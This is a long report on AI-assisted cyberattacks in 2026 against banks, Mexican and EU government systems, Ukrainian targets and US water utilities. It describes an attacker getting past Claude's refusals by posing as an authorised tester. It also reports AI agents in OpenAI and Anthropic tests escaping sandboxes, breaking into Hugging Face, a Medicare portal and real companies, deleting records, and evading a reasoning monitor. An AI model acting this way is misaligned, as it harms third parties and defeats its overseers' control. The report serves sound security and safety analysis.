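Park reported that South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) had reviewed 555 financial firms by 8 October and found security deficiencies at 130 of them. In November the FSC announced security checks at 580 companies and a review of their internal controls, to finish by the end of the month. Its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, said that executives, including chief executives, would be held accountable for serious failures or negligence. That gives them a personal reason to spend money on securing systems that earn the bank little, such as a loan brokers' portal, though it may also tempt a few to report a breach late.

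European banks were under binding rules before ARTEX existed. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to report major incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers. The most important banks must also undergo a realistic simulated attack at least every three years. British banks must set a maximum tolerable outage for services such as payments and show they can stay within it during severe disruption.

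These rules deal sensibly with shared suppliers and long outages, but a test every three years is too infrequent given how quickly attackers can now move. ARTEX was used against South Korean banks about three months after its publication. The rule about outages remains more useful because it applies whatever the cause. Mills reports that US banks have similarly prepared "day after" scenarios for quickly restoring customers' access after a successful attack.

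### Small losses and large warnings

Thieves stole about 1 billion won ($745,000) in the 40 South Korean leaks. Fraudsters took more than 30 times as much from Arup with one fake video call. The data losses were also modest, at least by South Korean standards. The retailer Coupang exposed the data of 33 million users in 2025, and the streaming service Tving exposed that of nearly 40 million in June 2026. The Indian total is unknown.

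The break-ins may lead to further losses. On 6 October the FSC warned customers of the hacked companies to expect phishing and loan scams. A caller who knows someone's income and loan limit can offer a believable loan, with or without a cloned voice. If the victim pays a fee for it, the loss will be counted in next year's fraud statistics, not among the losses from the break-ins. Hwang also raised the possibility that the attackers were only testing for weaknesses and would return with what they had learned.

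Regulators have warned for years about a rare and very large cyberattack on the financial system. Agents that got into dozens of firms came away with less than a million dollars, and core banking systems withstood the attacks. These are fair grounds for scepticism about the warnings, but small losses in a single autumn cannot tell us much about how rare a very large attack is.

The Indian cases are more worrying than the South Korean ones in this respect, even if they involved less data and fewer firms. Stolen customer lists do not stop a bank from making payments, but a bank that finds false account numbers and approvals in its records, and does not know how many there are, may have to stop payments until it has checked all its records.

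## Attacks on government systems

Governments hold records that people must provide, such as their income, address and medical history. Fraudsters can use stolen government records for years because a date of birth, unlike a card number, cannot be replaced. Spies want the same records to find people worth recruiting or watching, and they also want officials' correspondence. Other attackers try to disrupt public services, or to get money through ransoms and false claims for benefits and tax refunds.

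Government systems are also easy to break into. El Cronista's *Peligran los datos de millones de mexicanos* describes a leak of data from Mexican federal, state and municipal bodies, which the consultancy Salles Sainz Grant Thornton attributed to a criminal group called Chronus. Nobody has shown that the group used AI. TV Azteca's *Ciberataque filtró datos de instituciones federales, estatales y partidistas en México* reports that Mexico's digital agency acknowledged the attackers had used valid passwords. Some of the systems were more than 20 years old, and private companies ran some of the older platforms with poor maintenance and supervision. The consultancy also blamed low investment and rapid turnover of projects and administrations. Stolen passwords are easy to come by in Mexico, which Recorded Future (2026) places among the five countries with the most documented victims of infostealers,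 malware that collects saved passwords.

The chance that a flaw remains unpatched somewhere also grows with the number of agencies that patch separately. Suppose a government has 50 agencies and each has a 95% chance of having patched a particular flaw. If they patch independently, the chance that at least one has not is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If a single contractor with the same 95% reliability maintains all 50, that chance falls to 5%, but one failure then exposes every agency, as it does with banks that share a supplier.

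### The theft from Mexican agencies

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found that one or more attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Gambit first put the duration at roughly a month, as Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported in February. Live Science attributes the campaign to a small group of people, but Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* says Gambit found a single operator.

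The stolen data reportedly included 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the larger figure probably includes companies, dead people or duplicates. SOCRadar, a security company, also lists health information, employees' passwords and details about domestic violence victims, which could endanger them.

Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* provides independent evidence from a server that the attacker had left exposed, which held the attacker's conversations with Claude. The security company matched technical traces from the server to those that Gambit later published. The attacker scanned an agency's public servers for known flaws, then planted a small program on one of them to control it remotely. Working as an agent, Claude used that program to open a tunnel into the internal network and reach machines that outsiders could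 not contact directly. It searched configuration files, source code and logs for passwords, tried them on other servers and copied databases.

The agent kept notes on each victim in a separate folder, so it could reread them and resume unfinished work. According to the conversations, the attacker compromised six government bodies in the nine days from 27 December to 4 January.

Trend Micro found that the AI agent could go through code and logs almost immediately, which used to take a person a long time. This is particularly useful against governments, which may run 20-year-old systems that nobody on staff understands anymore. An AI agent can read the code of such a system and find a password that somebody left in it.

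Claude often refused requests that named a government target, but the attacker kept rephrasing them and eventually got past the refusals by presenting the work as an authorised test. SC Media reports that Claude also objected to requests to delete logs, and the attacker again overcame this by claiming to do security research. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, published by Mexico Business News, reports that the attacker turned to ChatGPT instead for some technical obstacles.

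Check Point calls AI the "operational core" of the attack. Trend Micro, which read the conversations, says the user watched the assistant closely and interrupted whenever it went in the wrong direction. Both descriptions may be accurate if Claude ran most of the commands and a person decided what they were for. Trend Micro also saw attacks fail because the victim had configured its network well and the agent found no way to move beyond the first machine.

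The conversations and Anthropic's response establish that the attacker used AI. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. However, SC Media reports that the tax authority and the national electoral institute deny the break-ins. The state of Jalisco has also denied a breach.

The files on the attacker's server are hard to reconcile with a complete denial, but they are weaker evidence of how much data was taken from the agencies. Models sometimes overstate their results, as Claude did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Gambit also had a reason to want attention. It had announced $61 million in funding a week earlier, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. The agencies had a reason to deny a breach,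 because they would have to answer to voters for it.

Mexico's government said in December that it was investigating a possible incident involving personal data at public institutions. heise online's *Claude* notes that it is unclear whether this incident is connected to the break-ins. If the break-ins began on 27 December, a statement made before that date could not refer to them.

The bans did not end AI-assisted attacks on Mexico's government. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, investigated an April break-in at a transport organisation, part of a campaign that also affected federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers repeatedly failed to copy the network's store of passwords before they found a workaround. Unit 42 infers that a language model wrote the scripts for the workaround, because they came in numbered versions, each fixing problems in the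 last, and a server in the campaign ran NextChat, a program for talking to several models. The server is stronger evidence than the numbered versions, since people also write scripts by trial and error.

### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it on 19 November, after Politico first reported it. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused part of the disruption.

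Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. But the Commission notified "affected individuals", which suggests that a smaller number of people may have had data exposed. Regnier denied that the Commission had hidden the attack and said publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. The size of the attacking team is not public, and the Commission did not say who might be behind the attack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

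Regnier confirmed on the record that the attackers had used AI tools. The claim that the tool was ARTEX rests on an unnamed EU official. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026), the official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified it. CERT-EU is well placed to know which tool was used, but it is unclear how much of the attack the agents carried out. Regnier's phrase "AI-generated cyber campaign" could describe anything from a fully automated intrusion to one in which AI wrote a few scripts.

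This was the Commission's third disclosed incident of the year. A breach in January involved software from Ivanti, a supplier to many organisations, and one in March involved the Commission's cloud infrastructure. Officials have not linked the three incidents.

### GREYVIBE and mediocre attackers

The security company WithSecure has tracked a group it calls GREYVIBE, which has attacked Ukrainian military, government, civilian and business targets since at least August 2025. The group sent phishing emails that impersonated senders including a Kyiv city official and the state emergency service. It also set up websites for fictitious adult clubs and used fake profiles of women on Telegram to direct soldiers to the sites. Visitors who installed the club app got spyware that copied their contacts, call logs, photos and last known location. On Windows computers, the group also stole files, saved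 browser passwords, and Telegram and WhatsApp data.

WithSecure says the group includes both developers and operators but does not give its size. It also withheld sensitive details about the victims, so outsiders cannot compare its account with the victims' own. The evidence that the group used AI is strong but indirect. WithSecure inferred AI use from marks that image generators had left in pictures and from signs of machine-written code, and it names ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Ideogram AI as likely tools.

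WithSecure rates the group's sophistication as low to moderate. The table sets what the group produced with AI against the weaknesses that remained.

| Task | What AI helped to produce | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving victims | pictures and websites for the fake clubs | the pictures carried signs of their origin |
| Writing malware | LegionRelay, a remote-control program, and its server software | design flaws let WithSecure watch the group for months |
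| Disguising code | several programs that scramble malware | the group uploaded test samples to VirusTotal, where security companies could find them |
| Working on victims' machines | commands and scripts as needed | on a few machines the group installed software that mines cryptocurrency, which can give an intruder away |

AI made up for the group's shortage of programmers but not for its poor judgement. LegionRelay worked well enough to steal data, but nobody noticed that outsiders could access part of the server behind it. An experienced developer might have found the flaw by reviewing the code, whether or not a model wrote it.

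WithSecure's *GREYVIBE*, the press release announcing the research, goes further and argues that AI is "closing the capability gap" for attackers who could not have run such an operation before. The research gives reasons to doubt this. WithSecure has no record of the group working without AI. It also suspects, with low to moderate confidence, that some members are current or former cybercriminals, who may have brought skills with them. A basic version of PhantomRelay, the group's other Windows malware, turned up in apparently unrelated criminal campaigns, so the group may not have written it. In the press release, WithSecure says language models helped develop all the group's custom malware, but in the research post it says this only of LegionRelay and some of the programs that disguise or launch malware.

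Published cases also make AI-assisted attackers look more careless than they are. WithSecure learned so much about GREYVIBE because of flaws in LegionRelay, and Trend Micro could read the Mexican conversations because the attacker had left a server open. A careful group using the same models would leave less for researchers to find and might never appear in a report.

### What spies and criminals each gain

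In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, as Martin reports. By November ARTEX had spread among criminals and state-backed groups. This proved the Five Eyes right about how quickly attackers would adopt AI, though it does not show that criminals and state-backed groups gain equally.

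Ransomware gangs have traditionally divided the work, and the proceeds, among people who break in, write malware and negotiate. An AI model can do some of those jobs for the price of a subscription. If Gambit is right about the Mexican case, one person broke into nine agencies in about seven weeks. Nobody knows how skilled that person was, so the case is better evidence that AI saves labour than that it replaces expertise.

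An intelligence service already has trained staff and a list of targets. AI gives it time to attack more of them, as Vapor Panda did when it aimed ARTEX at more than 200 organisations. AI may also make its attacks harder to attribute. Investigators link attacks partly through reused code, and WithSecure warns that a group that can frequently rewrite its malware with AI leaves fewer stable traces. This matters more to a government that wants to deny an operation than to a thief who will sell the data within a month.

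Spies who use commercial models also risk revealing what their government wants to know, and about whom, because the AI company can read their prompts. This matters less to criminals, who can open another account if one is closed, but a spy service cannot retract prompts it has already sent. It can avoid the risk by running a model on its own machines, and a state can afford the hardware more easily than most criminals can.

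On present evidence, AI gives weak attackers abilities they would otherwise have to buy, and lets strong ones run more operations with the same staff. Helping weak attackers probably produces more new attackers, but helping strong ones may do more harm to governments, because experienced spies are better at staying hidden and know which records are worth taking.

### Why a tool or a language does not identify the attacker

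ARTEX is a poor clue to who attacked the Commission, because thousands of people have copies. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a certain group was responsible. The group always uses ARTEX, and there is a 50% chance that any other attacker would have used it. Finding ARTEX then raises the probability that the group was responsible only to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. The increase will be even smaller as more attackers adopt the tool.

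Even a whole set of matching tools may be weak evidence that two attacks share an attacker. In April 2026 Trend Micro found a second campaign, in which AI agents attacked financial companies in Brazil. The campaign used several of the same tools as the attacker in Mexico, and the same method of tunnelling into networks, so Trend Micro at first thought the two might be connected. It now treats them as separate, mainly because one left Spanish text and the other Portuguese, though it says their relationship is unknown. Unit 42 found that the Mexican and Brazilian campaigns it studied shared some relay servers, and it also tracks them separately. One possible explanation for such similarities is that attackers who ask language models for help get similar advice, which tends to favour popular free tools.

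Language is a better clue to an attacker's identity than the use of a public tool, but it is easy to fake because a model can write code comments in Russian as easily as in English. Attackers may also choose a language to suit the intended victim. GREYVIBE's files included a Russian-language login page that imitated a military system. WithSecure's best guess is that the group made it to fool Ukrainian soldiers into thinking they had found a way into a Russian terminal.

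WithSecure therefore draws on several signs to argue that GREYVIBE speaks Russian. The group's control panels were in Russian, its operators translated between Russian and Ukrainian, and their activity over several months matched Moscow working hours. Faking all this for months would be much harder than planting a few comments. The signs show only where the operators probably work and what language they speak. WithSecure is highly confident that the attacks serve Russian interests, but it cannot say whether the operators are members of a state-backed group, criminals working under state direction, or a mixture of both.

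## Intrusions by AI agents that nobody ordered

In several incidents in 2026, agents that AI companies were training or testing broke into other organisations' systems, although no one had told them to attack those systems. Investigators who try to identify an attacker usually assume that somebody wanted the attack, which was not true in these cases. The use of AI is better established here than in most criminal cases, because the companies have records of what their agents did and have admitted it.

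### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed that an AI agent had attacked its systems. It did not yet know which model the agent used (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). It had no reason to think the attack was an accident, and it went to the police (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from its own agents (OpenAI, 2026).

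OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, an 898-task test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, some agents got online and looked for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might store.

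Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first running commands on one server, they had administrator rights over several groups of machines. An unreleased research model did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

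OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving each other notes and reaching the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | An alert, which they traced to ExploitGym agents | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
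| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert | Investigated, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The link came to light because OpenAI found Hugging Face keys among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the earlier signs as missed warnings. In June, at least, the detector worked and people investigated the alert, but they misjudged how serious the activity was.

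### The Medicare portal

The agent that broke into an Australian government website had been assigned to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

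On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice on the Hugging Face case and the risks of AI agents. An agent had got into the Medicare portal five weeks earlier, but the government did not yet know. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

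The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI apologised on 29 September and acknowledged that it should have notified Australia sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

In another case, OpenAI's agents used a public German wiki to store information and coordinate. When the administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI classed this as misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend) rather than a security incident. It has since attributed the Hugging Face attack to misalignment too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging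 Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that attack remains the most severe case the company has found.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

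All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. In each one, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
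| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows | Recognised that the company was real and continued, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Kept concluding that the internet was simulated |
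| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The research model may have held back by chance. When Anthropic reran the exercise from points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Mythos 5 got into the security company because its scanner had installed the package to check it for malware. Anthropic's September account, unlike its July one, mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records.

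Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website or bypassing a fee to access data. Some involved US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and reported minimal real-world effects. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

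### The Indian cases

On 15 October, India's CERT-In said several AI companies had voluntarily disclosed similar incidents. During research and evaluation on the open internet, their agents had reached Indian organisations' live systems and "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks", according to Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026). The agents used exposed credentials to read business records, some containing personal data or confidential material.

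None of the organisations had detected the access. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) reports that every case was discovered through a company's internal review, though Bot Mutiny also credits CERT-In's own search for such behaviour. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) notes that CERT-In named neither the AI companies nor the victims. Some of these cases may therefore be the same as ones OpenAI and Anthropic have described. These cases are separate from the criminal campaign that caused India's payment losses.

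### Why the agents went too far

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is probably right, but the lack of isolation explains only how the agents could reach a victim. OpenAI's agents had no open internet connection and got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in tests where OpenAI's models went beyond their limits, yet did not expect their behaviour. It told CyberScoop that its own choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but that the models also did "novel, potentially deceptive" things.

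Unclear scope explains more, at least for one model. Anthropic's instructions didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack, and Opus 4.7 assumed the real company was a permitted target. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Clearer instructions might have done less to stop Mythos 5. When researchers edited its transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September, admitting that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in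 which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

OpenAI's data give the best evidence that agents pursued a goal past its limits. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to each other. Agents that could reason for longer also joined the discussion more often.

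Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website didn't allow it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. The Medicare case fits the pattern, since the agent broke into the portal after failing to get data elsewhere.

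The evidence therefore suggests that the models' persistence was the main cause, and that the internet connection allowed it to lead to a break-in. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise argues that blaming a badly built test misses the point. But how often a model misbehaves varies greatly with its setup and from one model to another. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of a commercial product. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Both companies have an interest in showing improvement, and a model may behave differently in a simulation.

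### Pauses, new rules and investigations

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In an August interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had also paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) attributes this pause to a research model again gaining limited internet access.

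Under the new rules, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In May and June, staff saw the warning signs but did not order a halt, so this system would have made little difference then.

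Automatic monitoring could help with this, but Anthropic's tests show that one of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor accepted the model's conclusion that the internet was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the behaviour.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, according to Reuters. It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act applies. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out in August that the Act may not cover the model OpenAI blames. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act exempts such tests as research.

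The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to sell its research model, which supports the lawyers' argument. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test is no longer laboratory work once it reaches another company's servers, and the companies could reply that "testing in real-world conditions" means planned trials, not accidents. The exemption would also be harder to claim for any model already on sale at the time of the incident.

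### What changes when nobody meant harm

During the attack, the victim's situation is the same as in an intrusion that someone ordered. Hugging Face could not see the agents' purpose, and it had to replace its keys and clean its servers as it would after any break-in. Afterwards, the victim is better off in some ways than after a criminal attack. Nobody demands a ransom, and the developer can use its records to tell the victim what the agents took, which criminals rarely do. But strangers may still get the data, since OpenAI's agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data to places that anyone could read, although they encrypted part of it.

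Victims that don't notice an intrusion depend on the developer to search its records and tell them what it finds. This can take a long time, as it did in the Australian case, and a search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that the incidents raise questions about disclosure standards as well as liability. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and Information Age expects the Medicare breach to strengthen the case for it.

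Criminal law is hard to apply to these break-ins. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, makes unauthorised access a crime only if a person intends to gain access and knows they have no right to it. A model cannot stand trial, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted the break-ins. Prosecutors might have more success with offences that require only recklessness, especially if staff let a test continue after a warning.

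A victim that sues for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss, but does not have to prove intent. OpenAI's decision to continue after the June alert would help such a claim, and since July any developer would find it hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. The developer might reply that the victim had left its keys in public or used weak passwords. If an outside company built the test, it and the developer could also blame each other. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with its partner.

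Lawmakers could instead make developers pay for any damage their agents cause, however careful the developers were. Victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they cannot see. But the rule might also discourage developers from looking for incidents, because they would have to pay for the damage from each one they found. Most of the victims in these cases learned of the break-in only because a developer searched its own records and voluntarily disclosed what it found.

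## Attacks on water, power and other industrial systems

An intruder in a bank or ministry can copy or change data, and one in a waterworks can also reach the machinery. Causing lasting harm with that machinery is harder than reaching it. On present evidence, AI has helped attackers much more with reaching industrial controllers than with using them to cause damage.

### How a controller runs a process

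Many times a second, a programmable logic controller (PLC) reads its sensors, runs its program on the readings, and switches its outputs on or off. A PLC that fills a town's water tower might start the pump when the water falls below 3 metres and stop it at 6. Engineers often write such rules in ladder logic, a notation that looks like a wiring diagram. The two water levels are stored in the PLC's memory. An operator can change them from a screen in the control room, and so can an attacker who is able to write to that memory.

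A water tower may stand miles from the nearest office, so its PLC needs a network connection. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the PLCs attacked in July 2026 were plugged straight into cellular modems, with no firewall or gateway between them and the internet. CISA warned that even utilities with mature security should check for such modems, because a vendor or contractor may have installed them. The utility may therefore not know that its PLC is exposed, although anyone can find it through services that scan the whole internet.

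### Why access seldom causes damage

An attacker who wants to overfill a water tower must first find the memory location that holds the level at which the pump stops. The memory may show only a 6, which could also be a pressure or a chlorine dose. Even if the attacker changes the right number to 9, an overflow pipe may carry the extra water away, or a float switch wired directly to the pump may cut its power. Larger plants also have separate safety controllers that shut a process down when pressure or temperature passes a limit. An attacker would have to understand the process and get past each of these protections to burst a pipe or poison a town. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes this knowledge as the main obstacle.

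Disruption is much easier. An attacker who changes a PLC's password locks the operators out without knowing what the PLC controls.

Attackers may be finding it easier to learn how to damage industrial systems. The industrial security company Dragos found that attackers were mapping control loops in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. These loops are the combinations of sensor, controller and machine that keep a level or pressure steady. An expert quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* fears that AI can now learn about them from public drawings and manuals. Help Net Security reports that the security company Kaspersky expects attackers to benefit from the industrial problems that engineers type into public AI models. This prediction depends on the models retaining such details and revealing them to other users.

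### The warning about Siemens controllers

Attackers used AI-written scripts to read and change blocks of memory in Siemens S7 controllers, according to an August 2026 advisory (AA26-231A) from the NSA and its partner agencies. The scripts used a public code library for communicating with the controllers. The agencies said the attackers may have changed the memory for reconnaissance, to test what worked, or to prepare for a later attack. They listed injuries and broken equipment among the possible consequences but reported no damage.

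The targets included the safety versions of one Siemens model. Attackers who took control of these could disable one of the protections that normally prevent a wrong setting from causing an accident.

*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, an industrial security specialist, who called the activity "the first half of an effects operation". He said the second half would take few resources. His claim is more convincing for disruption than for damage. Months of reading a plant's memory can show which values change when a pump starts, but will not reveal a float switch that never communicates with the PLC. Proctor runs Frenos, a company that tests industrial systems for weaknesses.

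The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to write such tools. Part of that reduction comes from the library, which is older than today's language models and already handles communication with the controller. A competent programmer could have written similar scripts without AI, though probably not as quickly for as many controller models.

### The attacks on US water systems

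By August, attackers had disrupted water systems. In April, during the war between the United States and Iran, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other agencies had warned that Iran-affiliated attackers were causing operational disruption and financial losses. Help Net Security reports that the activity had begun by March and that the attackers needed no software flaw because they used the manufacturers' own configuration software.

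In the last week of July, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. One Monday morning, an operator in the town of Braham found that the treatment plant's pump was not working, which threatened the supply to homes (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, WNYC). In Clayton County, Georgia, officials issued a brief boil-water advisory after a pump station failed overnight. The WNYC report also mentions outages in New Jersey and Michigan.

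CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems, in at least 12 states, that attackers had targeted in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* counts these systems as utilities, but one utility can have several exposed systems, so the attackers may have targeted fewer than 100 utilities. They also may not have got into every system they targeted.

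Most of the reported methods required little knowledge of the industrial process. CISA said the attackers locked operators out by changing passwords and disconnected PLCs by changing their network addresses. Some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports loss of pressure and flooding. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. Some operators briefly suspended the water supply or had to deal with sewage floods, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

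CISA nevertheless said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. That assessment is fair for the country as a whole, which has tens of thousands of water systems, but less fair for a town where sewage spilled into the streets.

In at least one case, the attackers did more than lock operators out. An organisation told the FBI that somebody had altered its PLC project files, which it discovered when the ladder logic at several sites differed from what it expected. This is more worrying than a changed password because altered logic can run unnoticed, whereas a lockout is obvious at once. The FBI also found that several victims had similar networks set up by outside contractors. An attacker who gets into one of these networks can use the same method against the contractor's other customers.

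### The suspected link to Iran

US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attack but had not reached a definite conclusion, according to officials quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told PBS in early August that she would be "shocked if Iran wasn't behind this attack". She said investigators consider early on whether anyone has recently attacked similar targets. Iran-linked groups had, but an imitator would choose the same targets. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), an analysis for a Washington think tank, treats Iranian responsibility as settled. CISA did not name an attacker in its account of the July attacks (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*).

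The most detailed evidence came from Unit 42 on 30 November. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) describes its findings about an Iran-linked group that left slogans on operators' screens in 2023. The group then worked more quietly, building up more than 65 servers over 18 months. One of these servers gained software for another manufacturer's equipment every month from March to June 2026. The group copied project files from exposed PLCs, rewrote their control logic and falsified the values that operators saw. Its targets included US water utilities and the British energy sector. These findings show that an Iran-linked group had prepared for attacks like those in July. They strengthen the case against Iran but do not prove who carried out each attack.

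Iran-backed hackers also reportedly broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days at about the time the US attacks began. Sabin's summary of The Telegraph's report says the shutdown did not affect Britain's wider power supply. Markus Mueller, of the security company Nozomi Networks, told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the US and British attacks. The type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown, and nobody has shown that the attackers used AI.

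### Whether the water attackers used AI

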